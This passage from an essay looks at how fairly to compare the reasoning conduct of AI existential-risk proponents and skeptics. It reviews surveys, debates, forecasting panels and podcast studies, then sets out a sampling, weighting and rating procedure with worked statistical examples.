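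An organizer accepted that the group was selected, as one would expect at an event about existential risk, but doubted that the memos had swayed many people. Attendees' own votes had soon decided which memos got the most prominence, and many had probably answered before reading any. This answers the complaint about the memos fairly well but does little for the complaint about invitations. As another commenter pointed out, people can take existential risk seriously and still belong to quite different clusters. He or she listed five:

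- people around MIRI;
- supporters of the campaign group PauseAI;
- academic machine learning researchers;
- people who study the social and political side of AI safety;
- people around Anthropic.

Someone who had attended thought that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

If Jan's guess was right, the survey leaves the field's average very uncertain. The 30% who were represented averaged 34%. The field's average would be about 21% if everyone else averaged 15%, and about 52% if everyone else averaged 60%.

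The commenter who listed the clusters also proposed testing intellectual diversity by asking whether the organizers had invited the few people in each cluster who most strongly criticized the consensus. The suggestions included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Oliver Habryka for MIRI, Holly Elmore for PauseAI, Dan Hendrycks for academic machine learning, and Ben Hoffman and Michael Vassar for the social and political cluster. The commenter expected the summit to get a middling score.

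Checking whether an invitation list includes each camp's internal critics is a good test of whether it reaches the edges of a field. It also helps in judging conduct, because these critics probably know the most about their camp's lapses. But it doesn't show whether each cluster had its proper share of places, and invited dissenters may not come or may not answer the survey. A sample made up only of dissenters would also consist of extreme members, whose own conduct might be unusually good or bad.

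The summit could not have provided a sample of skeptics. A pseudonymous commenter, titotal, noted that someone who thinks advanced AI is far away has little reason to become an AI safety leader, and that AI ethicists are unlikely to attend such an event. Like AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers, the summit can help describe only one side.

### Opponents on a stage

The organizers of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, chose two speakers for each side of a June 22, 2023 debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. In one respect this was a better comparison than Ruth's, since all four were accomplished scientists and spoke for equal time under the same rules. But two people reveal little about a whole camp, and organizers who want to sell tickets have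 reason to pick famous people who disagree sharply.

Von Wendt (2023) reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that 67% of the audience agreed before the debate that AI poses an existential threat, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system then failed, so the organizers collected the second vote by email. An early count showed 61% agreement and the final count showed 64%, so the skeptics won under the event's rules.

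A three-point shift means very little, because no one has said how many people answered the email. If 500 had answered, and they were effectively a random sample of the audience, the margin of error would have been about four points. The audience was also not a random sample of the public. Its members, like the people at the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, were probably more worried than most.

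Even a large and reliable shift would only have measured persuasion, and an audience may reward a speaker for a misleading point that sounds like common sense. Von Wendt thought the skeptics gained ground this way, by reminding the audience that people have always feared new technology. He also admitted to being heavily biased toward the proponents. One of his readers, who had watched the same debate, had the impression that Tegmark kept using straw men and that LeCun and Mitchell made the best points. The vote cannot settle which of them was right. It might be possible to settle this by listing everything each speaker said about the other side and checking it against the recording and the speakers' published views.

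Averaging the two skeptics would also have hidden how much they differed. In von Wendt's account, LeCun thought superintelligence was possible and that people would build it safely, and he attacked nobody. Mitchell thought it was not possible in the foreseeable future and repeatedly called her opponents' worries unscientific. If that account is accurate, a viewer could have criticized skeptics' manners by quoting Mitchell or defended them by quoting LeCun.

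The clearest evidence about conduct came after the debate. Von Wendt had listed Bengio as putting the existential risk from AI at between 10% and 50%. Bengio wrote to say that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands he had asked for among researchers at a workshop. Von Wendt thanked him and promptly corrected the mistake in the table, which counts in von Wendt's favor. But Bengio was on his side and had written politely, and von Wendt might be slower to correct a mistake about LeCun.

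### Opponents in a forecasting panel

Also in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It looked for people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and recruited 11 for a "concerned" group and 11 for a "skeptic" group. Open Philanthropy, a funder that counts the dangers of advanced AI among its main concerns, recommended a $150,000 grant for the project. According to the summary the institute published with its 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the concerned group put the probability of such a catastrophe at 20% and the skeptics at 0.12%.

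Both groups' forecasts were far from the medians of the populations they came from. In the institute's forecasting tournament the year before, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The concerned group's figure was almost seven times the experts' median, and the skeptics' figure was about a third of the superforecasters'. Wording could explain part of the concerned group's higher figure, because an existential catastrophe can include outcomes other than extinction. But the same difference in wording should have raised the skeptics' figure, which was lower than the superforecasters' median. Selecting such participants was a sensible way to find the sources of a disagreement, but it makes them extreme examples of each side, at least in their forecasts of this risk.

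The two groups also differed in profession. Everyone in the concerned group was an expert in a relevant field, while the skeptics were mainly superforecasters. If the skeptics had been better at stating how uncertain they were, that might have been because skeptics are more honest about uncertainty, or because superforecasters practise putting numbers on it. Ruth's comparison of professors with television personalities had the same problem.

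The panel has one advantage over any survey in that its participants had to respond to each other's arguments. They still ended up almost as far apart as they began. Two careful people may understand each other's arguments perfectly and still weigh them differently, so the remaining gap doesn't show that anyone was stubborn, and a person who gives way too easily isn't being more responsible. The forecasts at the start and end can't show who misdescribed an opponent or ignored a reply, though a record of the discussions could.

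### What podcast guests said

*Why They Disagree*, by Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, comes closer to the way people argue. They used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI's risks into conclusions and their supporting premises. The 2026 version covers the first 493 episodes, except two that were unavailable, and contains 1,943 conclusions. Pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises, and optimistic ones on 5.47.

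This result does not show that proponents argue better, because a count of premises does not measure their quality. Koçak and colleagues say that they did not evaluate whether premises were sound. They suggest that pessimists on this podcast perhaps felt they had to argue at greater length.

Whether an extra premise strengthens an argument depends on how the premises fit together. If an argument needs all its premises to be true, and each independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 59% with five premises and 53% with six. But an extra premise can help if it adds a separate route to the conclusion. LeCun's case that people can manage catastrophic risks from AI had three parallel routes, while Roman Yampolskiy's case that nobody can control superintelligence forever was a single argument whose parts worked together. A sixth premise would therefore affect the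 two cases differently.

For 76% of conclusions, the language models supplied at least one premise that the guest had not stated. For example, they credited Yampolskiy with the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, which he would probably accept. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But completing people's arguments for them can make the arguments look stronger than they were. A guest who argued in fragments could end up with as many premises as one who spelled everything out.

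The averages also compare conclusions, which do not separate guests cleanly into proponents and skeptics. The conclusions cover every kind of risk from AI, including unemployment and loneliness, so a guest who expects mass unemployment but dismisses extinction would have contributed to both averages. Only 209 of the conclusions concerned existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 were optimistic and 16 were neutral. Even on that subject, some guests reached both pessimistic and optimistic conclusions at different points. Guests who reached many conclusions, or came back for another episode, also counted for more than those who reached one.

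Fridman's choice of guests limits the result further. After adjustment for topic, profession, gender and date, pessimistic conclusions still had about half a premise more than neutral ones, so his inviting more professors on one side doesn't fully explain the difference. But the adjustment can't show how people he never invited argue. Guests must also be willing to talk for two or three hours, which probably favors people with a lot to say. Fridman also chose the questions, and if he pressed pessimists harder for their reasons, they would have given more.

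Before the analysis, the language models summarized each guest's views and removed Fridman's side of the conversation, along with digressions and back-and-forth. That makes sense for mapping arguments, but it removes most of the evidence of dialogic irrationality, because a list of premises doesn't show whether a guest answered an objection or just repeated himself. The podcast's transcripts still contain this evidence, so Ruth could use the list of episodes and read the conversations herself.

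### Groups scored for expertise or accuracy

In a well-known 2010 study, William Anderegg and colleagues tried to score two whole camps in the dispute over climate change. They compared 1,372 climate researchers, some convinced that people are warming the planet and some not. They drew the convinced group mainly from contributors to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and signers of statements supporting its conclusions, and the unconvinced group from signers of statements criticizing those conclusions. Among the researchers who published most actively on climate, 97–98% were convinced. The unconvinced researchers had published less and received fewer citations.

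Saffron O'Neill and Max Boykoff objected that the paper put people with very different views under a single label. The paper also used different criteria for its convinced and unconvinced groups. A scientist could count as convinced by contributing to a technical report, but had to sign a public protest to count as unconvinced. This left out doubters who signed nothing, and they may have published more than those who signed. Better lists would have fixed that problem, but the scores would still have measured expertise, which Anderson treats as separate from honesty and epistemic responsibility.

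Forecasting accuracy may seem a better measure because it at least concerns what people said in public. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

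These results don't rank the camps, because the groups mix proponents and skeptics. Superforecasters did badly and experts did better, and in the adversarial collaboration the skeptics were mainly superforecasters and the proponents were all experts. But the institute had selected those people for their views. Grace and colleagues report that the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction at 3%. If a proponent is someone who puts it at 5% or more, at least half of those experts were skeptics, and a good record for AI experts as a group would be partly theirs. The company leaders are mixed too, since Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg both run companies that build AI.

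Results like these also depend on which forecasts someone scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* assesses predictions for a set of benchmarks and concludes that the median forecast mostly did well. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected a score of 40% and the best result was 40.7%. On another benchmark, they were 20 points too low. The two assessments cover different periods and people, so they don't contradict each other, but someone who read only one could form a very different opinion of forecasters from someone who read only the other.

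Accurate forecasts may also come from something other than good reasoning. The head of an AI company knows what its unreleased models can do, so he can predict next year's developments accurately without weighing any public evidence. He might also make the same prediction because it attracts investors, and turn out to be right. A careful outsider who gave the same development a 20% chance and explained why would score worse than he did if it happened, though she might have handled the evidence better.

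Todd's own record shows the difference between accuracy and conduct. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company leaders' hype. He later checked his numbers for the end of 2026, found that they had been too low, and said so publicly. Publishing them alongside everyone else's counts in favor of his conduct, even though they were inaccurate.

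## A sampling procedure for comparing camps

With no existing survey, debate or panel to rely on, an observer who wants to compare the camps' conduct has to draw her own sample. Ruth could do it in nine steps:

1. State the question.
2. Fix the membership rule.
3. Build one sampling frame for both camps.
4. Divide the frame into strata.
5. Choose the weights before scoring anyone.
6. Match roles across the camps.
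7. Sample each person's statements by one rule.
8. Hide names and conclusions from the raters where possible.
9. Report how the verdict changes under other choices.

She should write down her decisions before anyone scores a statement. Almost every step involves a choice that can favor one camp, and it is hard to choose impartially once the scores are in.

### The question and the list of people

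The question "Which side reasons more responsibly?" is too vague to guide a sample. Ruth has to choose which aspect of conduct to score and decide whether to study each side's ordinary members or the people the public hears. Suppose she asks how accurately people who argue in public about AI and extinction describe the other side's views.

The choice of measure can itself favor a camp. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) tested whether American conservatives are more rigid than liberals. The team included researchers who had published opposing answers. They listed 44 measures of rigidity, and each of the rivals rated every measure separately before they met. The only measure that satisfied them all was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. Ruth could ask a proponent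 and a skeptic to vet possible measures in the same way, though they might not agree on any.

A membership rule should be precise enough for a stranger to apply. If Ruth defines the camps by stated belief, her rule needs a threshold, a time horizon and a date. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* has a good example of a precise rule, although it defines experts rather than camps. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or at least three substantive research contributions.

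People near the threshold are the main difficulty. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute recruited its panel. The skeptics had all given AI extinction less than a 1% chance, and the institute expected the concerned participants to give an existential catastrophe more than 10%. These criteria left out people in between, though one concerned participant started at 4%, and many of the skeptics described themselves as concerned too. To compare whole camps, Ruth should keep the people in the middle and assign them by her rule.

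She should then find members of both camps in the same places. The study of climate contrarians and scientists took its two groups from different kinds of lists. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020) acknowledged in *Addendum* that this made it "tautological" to use those groups to show that contrarians get more coverage or that scientists have more authority. Eight people were also on both lists, some because of confusion over names and a few because they had done important climate research. Petersen and colleagues counted all eight as contrarians. Ruth should decide how to classify people who appear on both lists before she knows who they are.

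Her frame could be everyone who, in the past two years, published an opinion piece about AI and extinction in one of ten newspapers, testified about it to a legislature, or wrote a paper on it. This frame would miss skeptics who find the subject too silly to write about. The omission does little harm because her question is about people who argue in public, but she couldn't extend her answer to skeptics in general.

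### Strata and weights

Famous people get so much of the attention that an observer will hardly see obscure ones without deliberately looking for them. Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024) counted how often PolitiFact fact-checked each member of the US Congress from 2018 to 2021 in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*. One-fifth of the members received 90% of the checks, and most received none. Senator Bernie Sanders received more than all the members from 22 states combined. Greene and colleagues suggested adding checks on a random sample of members, stratified by state and seniority.

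Ruth could use scholars, company leaders and advocates as her strata, and draw names at random within each. Some people, such as a professor who also runs a campaign, belong in two strata. She could classify them by their main job at the time of each statement.

She then has to combine the strata into one score for each camp:

camp score = sum of (stratum weight × stratum mean),

where the weights add up to 1. The weights can decide the result, as in this example with two invented camps.

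| | Scholars' mean | Advocates' mean | Weighted 80/20 by headcount | Weighted 20/80 by audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp A | 7 | 5 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Camp B | 8 | 3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

Four-fifths of the people in each camp are scholars, so weighting by headcount gives Camp A 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6 and Camp B 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.0. But advocates have four-fifths of the audience, and weighting by audience puts Camp A ahead, 5.4 to 4.0. The camps tie when scholars get two-thirds of the weight.

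Both weightings are reasonable, since weighting by headcount describes a camp's members and weighting by audience describes what the public hears. Someone who has already seen the scores can therefore pick the one that favors her side and give a good reason for it.

Nobody knows the true weights, and audiences are hard to estimate because they include newspaper readers, podcast listeners and people who saw only part of a clip. But rough figures may be enough. Camp A leads as long as advocates have between 50% and 90% of the audience, so Ruth only needs to establish that their share is in that range.

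### Matching roles

Matching roles would have prevented Ruth's original mistake. The people she compares should also have had similar opportunities to answer the other side. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31. An observer who scored how thoroughly each group answered the other would partly be measuring how much time each group had spent.

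One objection is that matching can remove a real difference between the camps. Suppose that 80% of Camp A's members are scholars but only 40% of Camp B's are, with the same stratum means as before. Weighted by its own membership, Camp A scores 6.6 and Camp B scores 5.0. Camp B scores 7.0 if Ruth gives it the same mix as Camp A. Camp A is 1.6 points ahead without matching and 0.4 points behind with it.

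The unmatched figures show how a randomly chosen member of each camp behaves, while the matched figures show whether members of one camp behave worse than people in the same job in the other. Whether the difference in membership reflects badly on Camp B depends on its cause. If Camp B's institutions keep hiring careless advocates, the camp is partly responsible for its mix of members, and a matched comparison hides this. If its scholars simply have other things to write about, the mix is little evidence of anyone's conduct.

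So Ruth should report both figures. She should also avoid matching people on anything their conduct could have caused, such as their follower counts. If one camp's advocates gained their followers by insulting people and the other's by explaining things well, matching on followers would not make the comparison fairer.

Matching can even reverse a result, as it did when Petersen and colleagues compared only published researchers in mainstream outlets.

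### Choosing statements

Fact-checkers do not pick statements at random, which limits the use of their records as a source of scores. PolitiFact says it cannot check everything and so selects "the most newsworthy and significant" claims. Such selection may affect tallies like the several that Columbia Journalism Review discussed, in which Republicans' statements were two to three times as likely as Democrats' to get the harshest rating.

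Suppose two parties each make 1,000 checkable statements, 100 of them false, and a fact-checker picks 50 from each party. One party's falsehoods are more sensational and so more likely to be picked. The fact-checker finds that 25 of that party's 50 statements are false, compared with 10 of the other's. The resulting error rates are 50% and 20%, although 10% of each party's statements are false. Greene and colleagues found no evidence that PolitiFact checked Republicans more often than Democrats, but this does not show that the statements it picked were typical of either party.

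For each person, Ruth could draw five random dates from the past two years and take the first passage after each date in which the person describes an opponent's view. She should use the same kinds of source for everyone. Someone who doesn't know the study's purpose could pick the passages, since it is often debatable whether a sentence describes an opponent. Ruth should also publish the rejected passages. Greene and colleagues similarly recommended that fact-checkers document which statements they considered and how they decided what was checkable.

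This rule works badly for people who rarely mention their opponents. Ruth may find only one or two passages by a company leader, and his score will then be much less reliable than a forum writer's.

### Raters who belong to a camp

Most people who know enough about the dispute to judge the passages well have taken a side. Evidence from politics suggests that this affects their judgments. Allen, Martel and Rand studied Birdwatch, a program in which Twitter users flagged and rated misleading posts. According to Tech Policy Press, they found that users judged posts by people from the other party to be more misleading.

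The users may still have been right about the posts they flagged. MIT Sloan reports that professional fact-checkers evaluated 57 of those posts, and 86% of the 57 were rated misleading by at least one fact-checker. Agreement from one fact-checker is weak confirmation, but the result suggests that partisans are better at finding real faults than at looking for them evenly. Ruth should therefore assign passages to her raters rather than let them choose.

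She could also recruit equal numbers of raters from each camp. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* cites experiments in which small, politically balanced crowds were nearly as accurate as professional fact-checkers.

However, a balanced panel removes the bias only if both sides are equally biased. Suppose proponents take 1.5 points off skeptics' scores, skeptics take 0.5 points off proponents' scores, and everyone scores their own side correctly. The panel then takes an average of 0.75 points off skeptics and 0.25 off proponents, which moves the comparison half a point in the proponents' favor. The two groups of raters will disagree by two points about the gap between the camps, but their ratings alone can't show which group is more biased.

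Ruth could find out by adding pairs of invented passages. In one passage of each pair, a proponent misquotes a skeptic, and in the other, a skeptic misquotes a proponent in the same way. If the proponents on her panel score the skeptic's misquotation 1.5 points lower, she has an estimate of their bias. The hard part is writing pairs that both sides accept as equally bad. Bowes and colleagues did something similar with political statements, using only pairs that all the rival researchers considered fair.

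Names can bias raters even when no one has taken a side. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) asked researchers to review the same paper under different authors' names. When reviewers saw a prominent author's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% who saw no name and 65% who saw a little-known author's. If one camp's exemplars are more famous, raters who know their names may favor them for that reason.

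Language models have a similar weakness. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate how much they agreed with 4,800 statements. The models mostly gave similar ratings when they weren't told the source, but gave lower ones when told that the writer was from China. DeepSeek's model rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the writer was described as "a person" and 0% when the writer was described as "a person from China". Those models are now old, and they rated agreement rather than conduct, but Ruth would still be unwise to tell an AI rater which camp a passage came from.

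Unfortunately, removing the name may no longer hide the author's identity. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a machine learning conference that had never been made public. It named the right reviewer for 55% of them, without searching the web or seeing a list of candidates. Another model, Opus 5.5, named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it labeled as very familiar, but fewer than 2% of texts by people it labeled as completely unfamiliar. So hiding names from an AI rater would probably work for obscure people and fail for famous ones like Yann LeCun. A model that can name an author when asked might not use that information when rating, but Ruth would find it hard to tell.

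Rewriting the passages helps somewhat. *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used language models to remove stylistic habits from blogs and reviews, and cut a standard score for identifying authors by 60–70%. But Ruth can't rewrite a passage if she wants to know whether its wording is fair.

A writer's conclusions are even harder to hide from raters than names, because a passage about what proponents get wrong is presumably by a skeptic. The best remedy is to show raters only a description and the original text it refers to, and ask whether the description matches. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) suggests that showing raters the original would also reduce partisan bias.

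The ratings still have some value when the hiding is imperfect. Woon (2017), in *Political Lie Detection*, asked people to judge real statements by politicians, with and without the politicians' names. The names made people's judgments more polarized, but the judgments still mostly tracked those of an independent fact-checking organization.

### How many people to score

Suppose conduct scores have a standard deviation of 2 within each camp, and Ruth draws n people at random from each. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

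√(2²/n + 2²/n) = √(8/n).

With three people per camp, this is about 1.6, and the 95% margin is about 1.96 times as large, or 3.2 points. A camp could easily lead by two points by chance. For the margin to fall below one point, n must be more than 8 × 1.96², or 30.7, so Ruth needs about 31 people per camp.

Even then, she could easily miss a real difference. If the camps truly differ by one point, then with 31 people per camp she has only about an even chance of finding a difference larger than the margin of error. For an 80% chance, she would need about 63 per camp.

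The true difference may also be much smaller than a point. In their combined sample of 6,181 Americans, Bowes and colleagues found that conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about 0.05 standard deviations. That study covered ordinary citizens and a different kind of behavior, so the AI camps could differ by more. But if the camps also differed by only 0.05 standard deviations, the gap on Ruth's scale would be 0.1 points. To get the margin of error below that, she would have to score about 3,070 people per camp, or everyone on her list if it is shorter.

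The weights affect the margin too. Suppose both strata have a standard deviation of 2, and Ruth draws 25 scholars and 6 advocates per camp to reflect their numbers. Her margin is about 1.0 point if she weights them 80/20 by headcount, but about 1.8 points if she weights them 20/80 by audience, because six advocates then determine most of each camp's score. With 16 scholars and 15 advocates, the margin is between 1.1 and 1.2 points under either weighting. So if she plans to report both weightings, she should draw about the same number of people from each stratum.

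### Reporting other choices

Ruth could reasonably have set the threshold for a proponent at 1% or 5%, weighted by headcount or audience, and matched roles or not. That gives eight versions of the comparison, and she should report all of them. Researchers call this multiverse analysis.

It would be more useful for Ruth to report which choices change the verdict than to report that proponents win in six out of eight versions. She could change that count by adding versions that hardly differ, such as thresholds of 4%, 4.5% and 5.5%. *IPMAN*, a 2026 paper on how to display such analyses, notes that scholars tend to oppose drawing conclusions from counts. In the example with Camps A and B, Ruth could instead say that B leads only if scholars get more than two-thirds of the weight.

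Deciding which versions to include is hard. *Making Uncertainty Visible*, another 2026 paper, recommends that researchers include only comparable alternatives and justify each one. A threshold of 1% might meet that standard, but leaving people out because Ruth finds them annoying would not.

### Letting the camps choose

A much quicker method is to let each side nominate its own exemplars. The Forecasting Research Institute partly did this for its panel. It began its search for concerned participants with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which shares their concern about AI. It chose skeptics who had impressed its researchers or other forecasters with their reasoning and willingness to collaborate, and it wanted the concerned participants to be collaborative too. This was sensible for a discussion, but people chosen for good conduct can't show how common good conduct is in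 either camp.

Each side can game this method by nominating people with short, polished records. The method also requires someone with the authority to nominate, and skeptics have no organization that speaks for them.

If each camp chooses who represents the other, it will be tempted to pick the most embarrassing people it can find. The camp with the worst few members then loses, however careful everyone else is. Adding each camp's own nominees does not fix this. Suppose that 90 members of a camp score 7, five score 10 and five score 1. If the camp nominates the five who score 10 and its opponents nominate the five who score 1, the nominees average 5.5, while the camp's true mean is 6.85.

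Ruth could let each side veto the other's nominees, but each would probably strike out the other's most impressive people. Vetoes would be more useful on the sampling rules. If a proponent and a skeptic agree on the frame, strata and weights before Ruth draws anyone, neither knows exactly who will benefit. Someone who knows the field well could still guess, and push to include a newspaper whose columnists on the other side behave badly.

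Paired comparison is the best of these alternatives. Ruth would pair each proponent with a skeptic in the same role, for instance two professors with similar experience, and average the differences within pairs. If paired people's scores had a correlation of 0.5, she would need only 16 pairs to get the margin below one point, compared with 31 people per camp without pairing. The correlation could well be lower, and some people, such as the staff of MIRI, may have no counterpart.

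Pairs are also easy to game. Suppose Ruth admires a proponent and can choose his partner from five skeptics whose scores come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. If she picks the lowest-scoring of the five, that skeptic will on average score about 2.3 points below the mean of that curve. Drawing the partner at random would prevent this.

### A version for one afternoon

A reader who has only an afternoon can't score 31 people per camp, but she can check ten people fairly:

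1. Write down one question about one role, such as whether professors who argue about AI and extinction describe their opponents accurately.
2. Find one list that includes both sides, such as the guests on a podcast, and draw five proponents and five skeptics in that role at random.
3. For each person, take the most recent passage that describes a named opponent's view.
4. Look up what the opponent wrote or said, and decide whether the description is accurate. If possible, have a friend copy out the passages first without the names.
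5. Count the accurate descriptions on each side, and keep the list of people and passages so that others can check it.

At 20 minutes per person, this takes a little over three hours. If five of the ten descriptions are accurate and the camps do not differ, one side will still have at least four of the five about 21% of the time, so a four-to-one result is weak evidence. A five-to-none result would happen by chance less than 1% of the time and would be a good reason to check more people.
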